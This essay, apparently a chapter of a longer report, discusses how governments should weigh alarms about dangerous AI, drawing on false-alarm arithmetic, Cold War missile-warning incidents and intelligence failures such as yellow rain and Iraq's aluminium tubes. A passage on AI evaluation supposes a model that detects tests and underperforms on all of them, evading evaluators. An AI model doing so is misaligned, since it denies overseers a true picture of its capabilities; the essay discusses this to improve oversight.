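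The lighter restriction was justified even before the test, because the base rate of 2 per cent is already above the threshold of 1 per cent. The test adds a reason to lift the restriction from models that pass, since their probability of danger is only about 0.2 per cent.

### Ninety-nine false alarms

Grace uses the same reasoning to defend people who warn about AI. She observes that people now talk of "crying wolf" even when someone sincerely warns of a danger that doesn't materialise, although the boy in the fable lies. She suspects that people who see real risks from AI keep quiet because they expect to get only one chance to raise the alarm. She argues that if a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a wasted trip up the hill, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. At 99 the villagers only break even, because those trips and the useful one are together as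 bad as the attack, so they would still be better off with a more accurate lookout.

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Woods, 2022) describes a boy who repeatedly warns his village of a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. The villagers find no wolf the first two times and decide that he is an alarmist. The third time they stay at home, and the wolf eats them. Woods concludes that people should expect a long run of false alarms before an unlikely catastrophe, and that such a run is not strong evidence against it. The villagers were also unlucky to meet a wolf so soon. If each call carries a 5 per cent chance of a wolf, the chance of meeting one within three calls is only 14 per cent, and it takes 14 calls to exceed 50 per cent.

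One reader replied that the boy might mean two different things. He might mean that there is a 5 per cent risk every evening, in which case the villagers have misunderstood him if they come running. Or he might raise the alarm whenever he thinks the chance that a wolf is there *now* exceeds 5 per cent, in which case they would understandably ignore him, as people ignore car alarms. Warnings about AGI can be ambiguous in the same way. "AGI could come any year now" describes a standing risk and is a reason to prepare, while "this model may be AGI" is a reason to examine the model.

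The higher the probability a person gave in a failed warning, the more credibility they should lose. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander works through the example of fears that each new type of weapon the United States sent to Ukraine might provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. Suppose an observer gives even odds to two theories, one that each delivery carries a 2 per cent risk and one that it carries none. After three deliveries without a nuclear strike, the observer should still give the first theory a probability of 48.5 per cent. If that theory had put the risk at 90 per cent each time, its probability would have fallen to about 0.1 per cent.

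Alexander thinks critics of AI safety make this mistake when they argue that because earlier models were safe, the people who worried about them must be wrong about the next one. He compares these critics to a patient who survives 100, 250 and 500 milligrams of an experimental drug, concludes that the cautious doctor is a fraud, and dies after taking 1,000. The comparison works only if the risk grows at each step, as it plausibly does when models become more capable. It doesn't justify predicting a dictatorship with near certainty before every election.

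People who never give a probability or a date also can't use this argument as a defense, since nobody can tell how wrong they were. Grace would like people to keep scored records of predictions instead of denouncing every warning that comes to nothing. Those records would have to account for warnings that prevented a disaster. If a developer fixes a dangerous model because someone raised the alarm, the warning looks false to anyone who doesn't know about the fix.

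### Does the argument hold for AGI?

There are no past AGIs from which to calculate a base rate, so a regulator who puts it at 2 per cent is guessing. A rough guess may still be enough. After one positive from the illustrative test, the cheap measure is worthwhile if the base rate is above about 1 in 1,800, and the expensive one if it is above 2.7 per cent. People who disagree about whether the rate is 1 or 5 per cent can therefore agree on the cheap measure, but they will disagree about the expensive one. Institutions can sometimes set limits on the guess too. The National Research Council did not know how many spies worked in US security agencies, but it knew that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even allowing for many undetected cases, the council was confident that the rate was far below 1 per cent.

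A more serious difficulty is that responding to an AGI alarm can itself cause a catastrophe. Villagers who run up a hill for nothing lose an hour, but a government that orders an emergency shutdown might disable software that hospitals rely on, and a rival state that believes the alarm might decide to attack. Suppose each response causes a loss 1 per cent as large as the one it would prevent, and also has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. The average loss from responding rises to 1.5 per cent of the loss it would prevent, and the number of tolerable false alarms falls from 99 to about 66. Responding to 99 false alarms would carry a 39 per cent chance of causing at least one such disaster.

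The reply is that Grace is defending warnings, which don't have to trigger a dangerous response. Institutions can answer most warnings with a simple check and keep drastic measures for stronger evidence. This seems right to me, but it means that stakes a hundred times higher can justify a hundred warnings but not necessarily a hundred shutdowns.

Some people think AGI could cause human extinction, and that no finite number can represent that loss. If *L* is infinite, *C* ÷ *L* is zero, and under the rule a government should act on any rumour with the slightest chance of being true. But it also should not act if there is the slightest chance that acting would cause extinction, so the rule is unusable. A better approach is to compare the probability that acting would prevent extinction with the probability that it would cause it. If a shutdown would prevent extinction in 1 case out of 10,000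 and cause it in 2, the government should not order the shutdown, however bad extinction is.

A more sensitive alarm may still be justified when the worst outcomes matter most. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considers a month of forecasts for a rare hazard such as freezing days. In his example, average losses are lowest when the system gives false alarms on 8 per cent of harmless days, but limiting losses in an unusually bad month requires accepting false alarms on 23 per cent of harmless days. His model assumes that events are independent and that losses can be added up over time, so it offers only limited guidance about a one-off catastrophe.

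Finally, false alarms may make people less likely to act on the next warning. Roulston and Smith built a model of this effect. In one case the cost of acting was 1 per cent of the loss, so the simple rule would set the threshold at 1 per cent, but the best threshold was about 30 per cent. Raising the threshold to that level cut average costs by more than half. Roulston and Smith assumed that false alarms reduce compliance, so their model can't show how strong the effect is in real life. The benefit also nearly disappears when the danger is rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, because they then act only on near-certain warnings, which hardly ever come.

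Ignoring a warning can also be rational. A wolf attack may be a hundred times as bad for the shepherd as a trip up the hill, but only ten times as bad for his neighbours as their own trip. Once there are more than 9 false alarms for every real one, the neighbours have good reason to stay at home, long before the shepherd has reason to stop calling. A hospital that has to switch off a useful AI system is in a similar position, because its work is disrupted by a precaution that mostly protects other people. A government could compensate the hospital for the disruption.

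Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters publish probabilities and leave each user to decide when to act. The shepherd and his neighbours could then respond to the same forecast at different thresholds, and the boy wouldn't have to guess how patient they were. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier studies in which people made better decisions with probabilities than with only a best guess, though their results were still short of optimal. A ministry that hears of a 5 per cent chance that a new model can break into the power grid can compare that figure with the cost of its precautions, which it can't do with an announcement that AGI has arrived.

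## Confirming a signal before acting: missile warning

Missile warning shows how hard it is to make a second check independent of the first. For decades American officers have had to judge within minutes whether a signal means a nuclear attack, and declassified records describe several false alarms.

### How a warning moved up the chain

In the 1970s and 1980s, satellites and radars sent their data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. NORAD passed its analysis to the Pentagon's command post, to a backup post in Maryland and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers. After a run of false alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the system for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes three levels of conference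 between these command posts.

In a *missile display conference*, duty officers at the four posts compared their data, and NORAD's commander decided whether there might be a threat. If so, a *threat assessment conference* brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It also set off precautions, such as preparing aircraft to take off before an attack could destroy them on the ground. A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the president.

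NORAD's own counts appear in a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
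| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. The routine conferences dealt with non-threatening events or changes to the sensors, so the 999 possible threats, of which only six went further, better show how much the first step filtered out. The number of possible threats rose almost sixfold in these years, but Marsh attributes this to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules about when to call a conference.

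The sensors detected a real launch in at least one of the six threat assessment conferences that Marsh calls false alarms. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

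### Two kinds of sensor

The satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars tracked the missile itself. The military calls checking one against the other *dual phenomenology*. Reflected sunlight can look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but it does not return a radar pulse. A dead rocket falling out of orbit can look like a missile to a radar, but its motor is no longer burning, so the two types of sensor are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. If both detected a launch, NORAD's commander could report "high confidence" to the president.

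Officers also used weaker checks. Early on 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) reports that the duty officer considered bringing in the defense secretary, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time passed. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket. In June 1978, a computer error at a radar site led to a seven-minute conference. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) explains that an attack seemed very unlikely from the start because that radar was one of the last that a real missile would have reached.

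Waiting for a second sensor leaves less time to decide on a response. By Marsh's estimates, a satellite could detect a launch within about two minutes, but radar confirmation took 5.5 to 9.5 minutes. A missile from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to arrive, which left the president 14 to 21 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine could arrive in 12 minutes, which would have left three minutes at most, and possibly none.

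Marsh also estimated how often both types of sensor would give a false alarm together. She assumed one false alarm a year and calculated the probability that a second would follow within 27 minutes, so that the two overlapped for long enough to launch missiles in reply. This is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, so it should happen about once in 19,500 years. The calculation treats the false alarms as independent, but one fault in a computer that handles data from both types of sensor could produce both at once. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 began in NORAD's computers.

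### Exercise data on the live display

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that 1,400 approaching missiles appeared on the screens. The data came from a simulated attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a report sent with a cover note by Odom (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979).

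The same false picture appeared at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, but those posts also received some data directly from the sensors, and within 60 seconds officers there noticed that the two did not match. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had detected none, and working satellites showed no launches. Brown wrote that the threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says eight. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

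Declassified records leave the cause of the false alarm uncertain. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) says NORAD was using attack software to test its computers when the simulation somehow moved to the live display. Four months later, NORAD's commander, Hartinger, reported that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. UPI (2019) instead blames a lieutenant colonel for loading a war-games tape into the wrong machine.

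NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer system for testing but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning, and NORAD built a test facility away from the mountain.

### The 46-cent chip

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

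Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the posts had recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standard procedure, the conference put the Pacific Command's airborne command post on standby. It took off *after* NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was wrong, and stayed in the air for several hours.

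NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false attack appeared again. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, lists another threat assessment conference for this alarm. But the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, says officers stopped the alarm before it reached that level.

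Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. To check that its lines were open, NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's officers could not see the error because they had no display of what the system was sending. This explanation was not certain. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

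NORAD removed the missile counts from the line-check message, added error checks and gave its officers a display of outgoing warnings. Strategic Air Command had sent crews to their bombers at any sign of attack. Under most conditions, it now told duty officers to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first. GAO later put the cost of correcting the problems behind the 1979 and 1980 alarms at more than $16 million.

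### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the satellites' command bunker near Moscow. According to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), he later said he had defied protocol by refusing to pass on the alert.

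In later interviews, Petrov explained that he had expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had shown nothing. The radars could not see over the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection in the first several minutes was only weak evidence against an attack. He had to decide before the radars could confirm or rule one out, and he said he was far from sure. The usual explanation for the alarm is that a satellite picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. Soviet engineers later began checking such signals against a satellite in a different orbit.

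Petrov's argument from numbers was reasonable, and Marsh likewise writes that a massive launch is strong evidence of a real attack. But an officer in Colorado using the same argument in 1979 would have wrongly concluded that the attack was real, because the false display showed 1,400 missiles. The argument would also fail if an enemy fired only a few missiles at the other side's leaders. Direct sensor data, which showed that the American alarms were false, were much better evidence than the number of missiles.

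The political background made the Soviet alarm more dangerous. The AI Incident Database quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, as saying that Soviet leaders believed the Reagan administration was preparing to strike first. Blair thought the incident was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Its early path looked to Russian radar operators like that of a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear response. Within minutes, officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The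 two countries later improved how they passed on such notices. Analysts still disagree about how close Russia came to treating the rocket as an attack.

No sensor had malfunctioned, so a second sensor would only have confirmed that a rocket was in the air. The crew needed the Norwegian announcement to know that the launch was not an attack. NORAD faced the same problem with the Soviet training launch of March 1980.

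### Did the safeguards work?

Brown told Carter that the events of November 1979 were reassuring overall, because the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about the events of June 1980. They found that the machines had produced false information but people had recognised it, and that officers could easily reverse the precaution of starting bomber engines. The senators were less sure that officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first.

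Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, drew a different lesson in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or tense relations with Moscow. He thinks officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape because that was easier than admitting that the warning system was badly designed.

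He also argues that redundancy, or adding backups and extra checks, can itself cause accidents. Each addition makes a system more complicated, so its parts can interact in more ways that nobody has foreseen. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US military hurriedly turned a space-tracking radar in New Jersey towards Cuba for extra warning. On 28 October 1962, its operators reported a missile heading for Florida. A test tape had been simulating a launch from Cuba just as a real satellite came into view.

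Much of the record from 1979 and 1980 supports Sagan. The November alarm came from testing the warning system, the first June alarm from a message meant to check that the lines worked, and the second June alarm from the search for the cause of the first. The conference that the duty officer called to reassure everyone also contributed to an aircraft taking off.

But redundancy also exposed these alarms as false. Officers could quickly reject NORAD's false displays because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. Sagan's argument is strongest against safeguards like the line-check message, which shared a format and a transmitter with the real warnings.

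The fact that no alarm led to war proves little by itself. If each of the six threat assessment conferences had carried a 10 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of getting through all six safely would still have been 53 per cent. How officers detected the errors is better evidence. It is more encouraging for 1979 and 1980 than for 1983, when the outcome depended on one man's willingness to break the rules.

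### What would count as a second sensor for AI?

Suppose a developer reports that its new model broke into a test network in 12 of 20 attempts, and a government institute repeats the test with the same tasks and software. The institute might catch a mistake in the developer's arithmetic. But leaked solutions to the tasks would raise both scores, and software that erased the model's memory would lower both.

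To work like a second sensor, the institute would need to write new tasks and keep them unpublished, build its own harness, and score the results itself. It would also need direct access to the model, just as the command posts needed data that had not passed through NORAD. Reading the developer's test logs is not enough, because any error or forgery in them would carry over into the institute's conclusions.

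Two evaluators who do all of this are still testing the same model. A missile can't change course in response to radar tracking, but a model that can detect tests may underperform in all of them. If it does, adding evaluators won't reveal what it can do, though a different kind of evidence might, such as records of what it has done in ordinary use. If the model's output describes an unknown flaw in widely used software, engineers can check whether the flaw is real.

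Evaluators also need to judge how much weight to give a negative result. In November 1979, the absence of missile detections by satellites and radars was informative because officers knew the sensors were working. An institute that fails to reproduce a dangerous capability may have used worse software than the developer. It could first try its method on an older model known to have a similar capability. If the method misses the capability there too, the negative result is weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

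Officials can also mistake other people's reactions for confirmation. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* describes how one country might raise its readiness while it checks a false alarm. The other country would detect this and respond, and its response would seem to confirm the alarm. With AI, one company might pause a model because of a rumour, and a second might tighten security because the first had paused. An official would then see two companies taking the danger seriously, although both were reacting to the same rumour.

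An AI alarm usually leaves more time for these checks than a missile warning does. If the model is still inside the company, the developer can keep it there for several days while outsiders build new tests. If the model is already attacking outside computers, investigators have less time, but they can look for evidence on those computers.

A claim that AGI has arrived is harder to confirm than a missile warning, no matter how much time evaluators have. A missile is a physical object that a second sensor can detect, and on 3 October 1979 the duty officer could watch the predicted time of impact pass. There is no agreed physical event that marks the arrival of AGI, and no deadline after which everyone would accept that the alarm was false.

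## Interpreting ambiguous evidence: suspected weapons programmes

Arms inspectors call an object *dual-use* if it has both a permitted and a forbidden use. Analysts can observe such an object perfectly and still be wrong about its purpose. A second photograph of an aluminium tube confirms only that the tube exists, unlike a second radar, which can confirm that a missile is in the air. Much of the evidence about AI is ambiguous in the same way, since a developer that suddenly buys more chips or publishes more research may have an alarming reason or an ordinary one.

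### The Kara Sea earthquake

In August 1997, American satellites photographed Russian technicians lowering equipment into the ground at the nuclear test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. The year before, Russia had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests. On 16 August, seismometers detected a small tremor in the region close to 5 a.m. local time, which seemed to match the punctuality of past Russian tests. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) quotes an intelligence analyst who called the activity at the site "a dead ringer" for earlier tests.

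The activity may have had an innocent explanation, because the treaty allows experiments that use ordinary explosives to squeeze nuclear materials, as long as no chain reaction starts. The United States ran such experiments in Nevada, and *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) reports that the preparations look nearly identical to those for a nuclear test. The photographs therefore could not show which of the two Russia was preparing.

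The location of the tremor could have settled the question. Seismologists use the delay between a tremor's fast P waves and its slower S waves to calculate its distance from a station. By coincidence, the tremor and the test site were almost the same distance from a Finnish station that the United States relied on, so the delay there matched that of a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. Analysts needed data from other stations to tell the two places apart, but a committee chaired by the CIA threw out the signals from Russia and Sweden because it thought the sensors were poorly calibrated. The remaining data did not rule out the test site.

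About an hour after the tremor, an international data centre in Virginia had used more stations to locate it at sea. Richards and Kim (1997) showed in *Nature* that the delay at another Finnish station was about eight seconds longer than for the 1990 test. That put the tremor at least 80 kilometres from the test site.

Even the CIA's committee thought the tremor had probably happened at sea. But its 18 August alert to policymakers stated that the event had definitely occurred at the test site, and mistakenly listed the coordinates of an old Russian test. One recipient said the alert conveyed "very high confidence" that an explosion had occurred there. Two days later, the United States formally complained to Moscow.

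Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the event was offshore. The committee agreed in a classified report in early September, adding that the tremor was unrelated to the activity at the site. In mid-October, Robert Bell, a National Security Council official, was still telling a reporter that the event was more likely than not an explosion. The CIA (1997) announced in November that the event was almost certainly not nuclear, but that experts could not be sure whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

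The CIA had some reason to be unsure what caused the event. Richards and Kim thought the P waves were weak compared with the S waves, as they are in earthquakes. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997), from the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, called that comparison inconclusive, but it expressed no doubt about the location and reported a smaller tremor from the same place four hours later. *Comparison of Location Procedures* (Schweitzer and Kennett, 2007) concluded that the event was most likely an earthquake 10 to 30 kilometres down, much deeper than anyone tests bombs.

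### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with trichothecenes, poisons produced by moulds. Hmong refugees from Laos, whose people had fought alongside the Americans there, described aircraft spraying a deadly yellow liquid, and some handed in leaves with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported trichothecenes in several samples. In February 1982, US intelligence agencies conceded they had no scientific proof of the Soviet role but called the case "thoroughly convincing", according to *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001).

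A month earlier, a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, had looked at a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries later found the same in at least 100 samples. American officials then suggested that the Soviets had added pollen so that the poison would lodge in people's lungs, and one toxicologist called the result a "very clever, clever mixture". Nobody had predicted the pollen from the weapon theory, and officials changed the theory to fit it without checking whether the dried spots turned into breathable dust. The spots did not turn into such dust.

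Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, helped organise a meeting of government and university specialists in 1983. Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, had found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A Soviet factory was very unlikely to have produced such variety. A botanist at the meeting suggested phoning Thomas Seeley, who had studied wild bees in Thailand. After hearing the spots described, Seeley said they were bee faeces.

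The following March, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched a swarm of bees, flying too high to be seen easily, cover an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of such spots in a few minutes. Meselson and Robinson (2008) add in *The Yellow Rain Affair* that Chinese villagers had feared the same kind of shower in 1976. Scientists in Nanjing traced it to bees and published their finding in 1977, but Western investigators did not learn of the article until 1983.

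The other evidence also weakened when investigators rechecked it. A US Army team had let its interpreters select only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks. A man who had described seeing six people die later told a team from the State and Defense departments that he had heard about the deaths from others. A resistance leader had spent eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened, and he said he had never experienced one.

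An Army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. Neither it nor Porton Down found them even in the sample for which the Minnesota laboratory had reported the highest level. The Minnesota laboratory had also reported the toxins in 24 of 146 supposedly unexposed controls. Those people may have eaten mouldy food, or the Minnesota laboratory may have contaminated the samples, since it had worked with large amounts of the same toxins.

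Some of this is still disputed. Defenders of the accusation argue that the toxins could have broken down before the later tests, and cite an experiment in which trichothecenes disappeared from leaves within a week. Meselson and Robinson reply that pure toxins are stable and that nobody has shown they would decay under the laboratories' storage conditions. The defenders also say that refugees' reports from distant regions matched intelligence on military operations. When Tucker wrote in 2001, the United States had still not withdrawn the charge.

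Meselson is a party to this argument, but the case that the yellow spots were bee faeces is very strong. It removes the main physical evidence for the attack that Haig described, though it does not prove that nobody ever used a chemical weapon in Laos, where the government refused to let United Nations investigators visit the alleged sites.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In early 2001, American agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were rotors for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Specialists at the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories thought they were casings for short-range rockets, and so did experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003).

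The alloy's strength suited both rockets and centrifuges, so other facts were more useful for telling which the tubes were for. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that the alloy and dimensions were identical to those of tubes Iraq had bought for rockets in the 1980s, and that Iraq had built much better centrifuges before the 1991 Gulf War than these tubes would have allowed. A centrifuge plant would also have needed hundreds of thousands of other specialised parts, and there was no sign that Iraq was trying to buy them.

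In their joint National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies argued that Iraq had agreed to pay premium prices for the tubes, which suggested that it valued them highly. But according to Brookings, an American manufacturer had quoted the Energy Department a higher price for the same tubes. Most agencies concluded that the tubes, together with purchases such as magnets and machine tools, were "compelling evidence" that Iraq was restarting its nuclear weapons programme.

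The estimate recorded the Energy Department's view that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The department still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, so a hurried reader could have taken its dissent for a minor technical point. But the judgement that the programme had restarted "hinged chiefly" on the tubes, according to a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, quoted in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005). If the dissenters were right, most of the case for a nuclear programme rested on a mistake about the tubes.

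The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no active nuclear weapons programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the information US intelligence agencies already had indicated that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets, as the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports. The Silberman-Robb commission told the president that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, according to Secrecy News' *WMD Commission* (2005). Better spying would have helped, but to judge the tubes correctly, the agencies mainly needed to give more weight to centrifuge experts.

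### Confidence, dissent and pressure

Intelligence analysts distinguish how *likely* a conclusion is from how much *confidence* they have in that judgement. "Probably a test, low confidence" means the evidence is thin and the next report could reverse the conclusion. Policymakers need both, and the Kara Sea alert shows how easily the confidence level gets lost. A safer alert would have put the alternative in the same sentence as the warning: "possibly a nuclear test, but more likely an event at sea, and we should be able to tell which with data from more stations."

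The phrase "most agencies believe" is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because it gives an agency with no centrifuge engineers the same weight as one with many. A recorded dissent is more useful if it explains which other conclusions would no longer hold if the dissenters were right. Later documents also need to include it. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted a separate claim, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, but the Arms Control Association found that some later reports omitted its dissent.

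Investigators disagree about how far political pressure distorted the Iraq case. The Silberman-Robb commission found no indication that the agencies had distorted the evidence, but SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* notes that it had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* reports that Senator Jay Rockefeller, whose committee did look into this, accused the administration of repeatedly presenting unsubstantiated or contradicted intelligence as fact. Both can be true, since officials can exaggerate an estimate that analysts wrote in good faith.

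Once a government has accused another in public, it also has a reason not to correct itself. The State-Defense team in Thailand reported in 1985 that the information on yellow rain was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The US government never publicly acknowledged this finding, and Meselson and Robinson learned of it only from declassified telegrams.

Outsiders could correct the Kara Sea error much faster because many seismic stations share their data openly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent* reports that university seismologists faxed one another recordings of the tremor and of past explosions so they could judge for themselves. The Pentagon still withdrew permission for the head of the Virginia data centre to present its analysis at a conference that September.

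A panel convened by the CIA defended the agency's speed, saying that policymakers expected a rapid answer and that the detailed analysis took weeks. This is only a partial excuse, because the data centre's estimate of the event's location was available within an hour. The CIA took the episode as proof that small events are hard to identify. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* draws the opposite lesson, that an unfinished monitoring network had accurately located a very small event.

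### Analysis of competing hypotheses

In all three cases, officials gave too much weight to evidence that fitted the dangerous explanation but also fitted an innocent one. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a method to prevent this and described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence analysis. The method has eight steps. Analysts:

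1. list all the reasonable explanations, preferably with help from people who think differently
2. list the evidence, including things they would expect to see but haven't
3. draw a table and judge how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation
4. remove evidence that fits every explanation equally well, and reconsider the list
5. try to *disprove* each explanation, and favour the one with the least evidence against it
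6. check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong or forged
7. report how likely all the explanations are, not just the winner
8. say what future events would change their minds.

The fourth step follows from Bayes' rule, which in this form compares the odds of two explanations:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if dangerous) ÷ P(evidence, if innocent)

If Russia would have lowered equipment into the ground for either kind of experiment, the photographs are equally likely in both cases and don't change the odds. In the Iraq case, the lack of observed purchases of centrifuge parts is much more informative. Suppose analysts had a 10 per cent chance of seeing no such purchases if Iraq was building centrifuges, and a 95 per cent chance if it was building rockets. Someone who began with even odds should then put the probability of centrifuges at about 10 per cent.

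### An unexplained jump in research

Suppose a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models normally completes about 20 research projects a quarter, then announces 80 in one quarter. A ministry's analysts think of four explanations. The company's AI systems may now be doing most of the research (*automation*). The company may have quietly taken over another laboratory and its staff (*expansion*). It may have saved up finished work and released it all at once (*backlog*). Or it may have split its work into smaller projects and counted weak results it used to discard (*padding*).

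The table shows how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation.

| Evidence | Automation | Expansion | Backlog | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use AI tools every day | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Payroll records show no new researchers | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Most experiments began this quarter | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Outside specialists find the results as substantial as before | Likely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
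| Logs show AI agents choosing and running most experiments | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |

The analysts should cross out the first fact, even though a journalist might find it the most striking. Each of the next three counts against one innocent explanation. If all three are true, automation is the only explanation on the list with no evidence against it. The logs are the most direct evidence for automation, but the company controls them, so the analysts should ask what they would conclude without the logs.

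They should also check the next quarter's output, which should fall if the company has emptied a backlog and stay high or keep rising if its AI systems are doing the work. The cause might also be a mixture, or something not in the table, such as a new technique that makes each experiment ten times cheaper. Even firm evidence of automation wouldn't show whether the systems can do anything besides AI research.

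### Does the method work?

The US government's 2009 guide for analysts and a 2013 handbook from the British Ministry of Defence both include Heuer's method, but the experimental evidence for it is weak. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave a probability problem to analysts who had just learned the method and to others from the same cohort who had not. Those who used the method gave answers that broke the rules of probability more badly and were marginally less accurate.

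In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined how the 50 analysts in that experiment had used their information. The group using the method was less likely to take account of relevant base rates. Both papers draw on one experiment, so they shouldn't count as two separate failures. In a different test in 2019, Whitesmith found that the method did not reduce confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes), the problem it was meant to solve.

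Neglecting base rates matters a great deal for AGI alarms. The table has no row for how likely each explanation was at the start, and Dhami and colleagues note that the method can depart from Bayes' rule when some explanations begin far more likely than others. If the chance of automation was only 2 per cent to begin with, evidence that favours it by five to one raises that chance to just 9 per cent, so automation could have the best column in the table and still probably be wrong.

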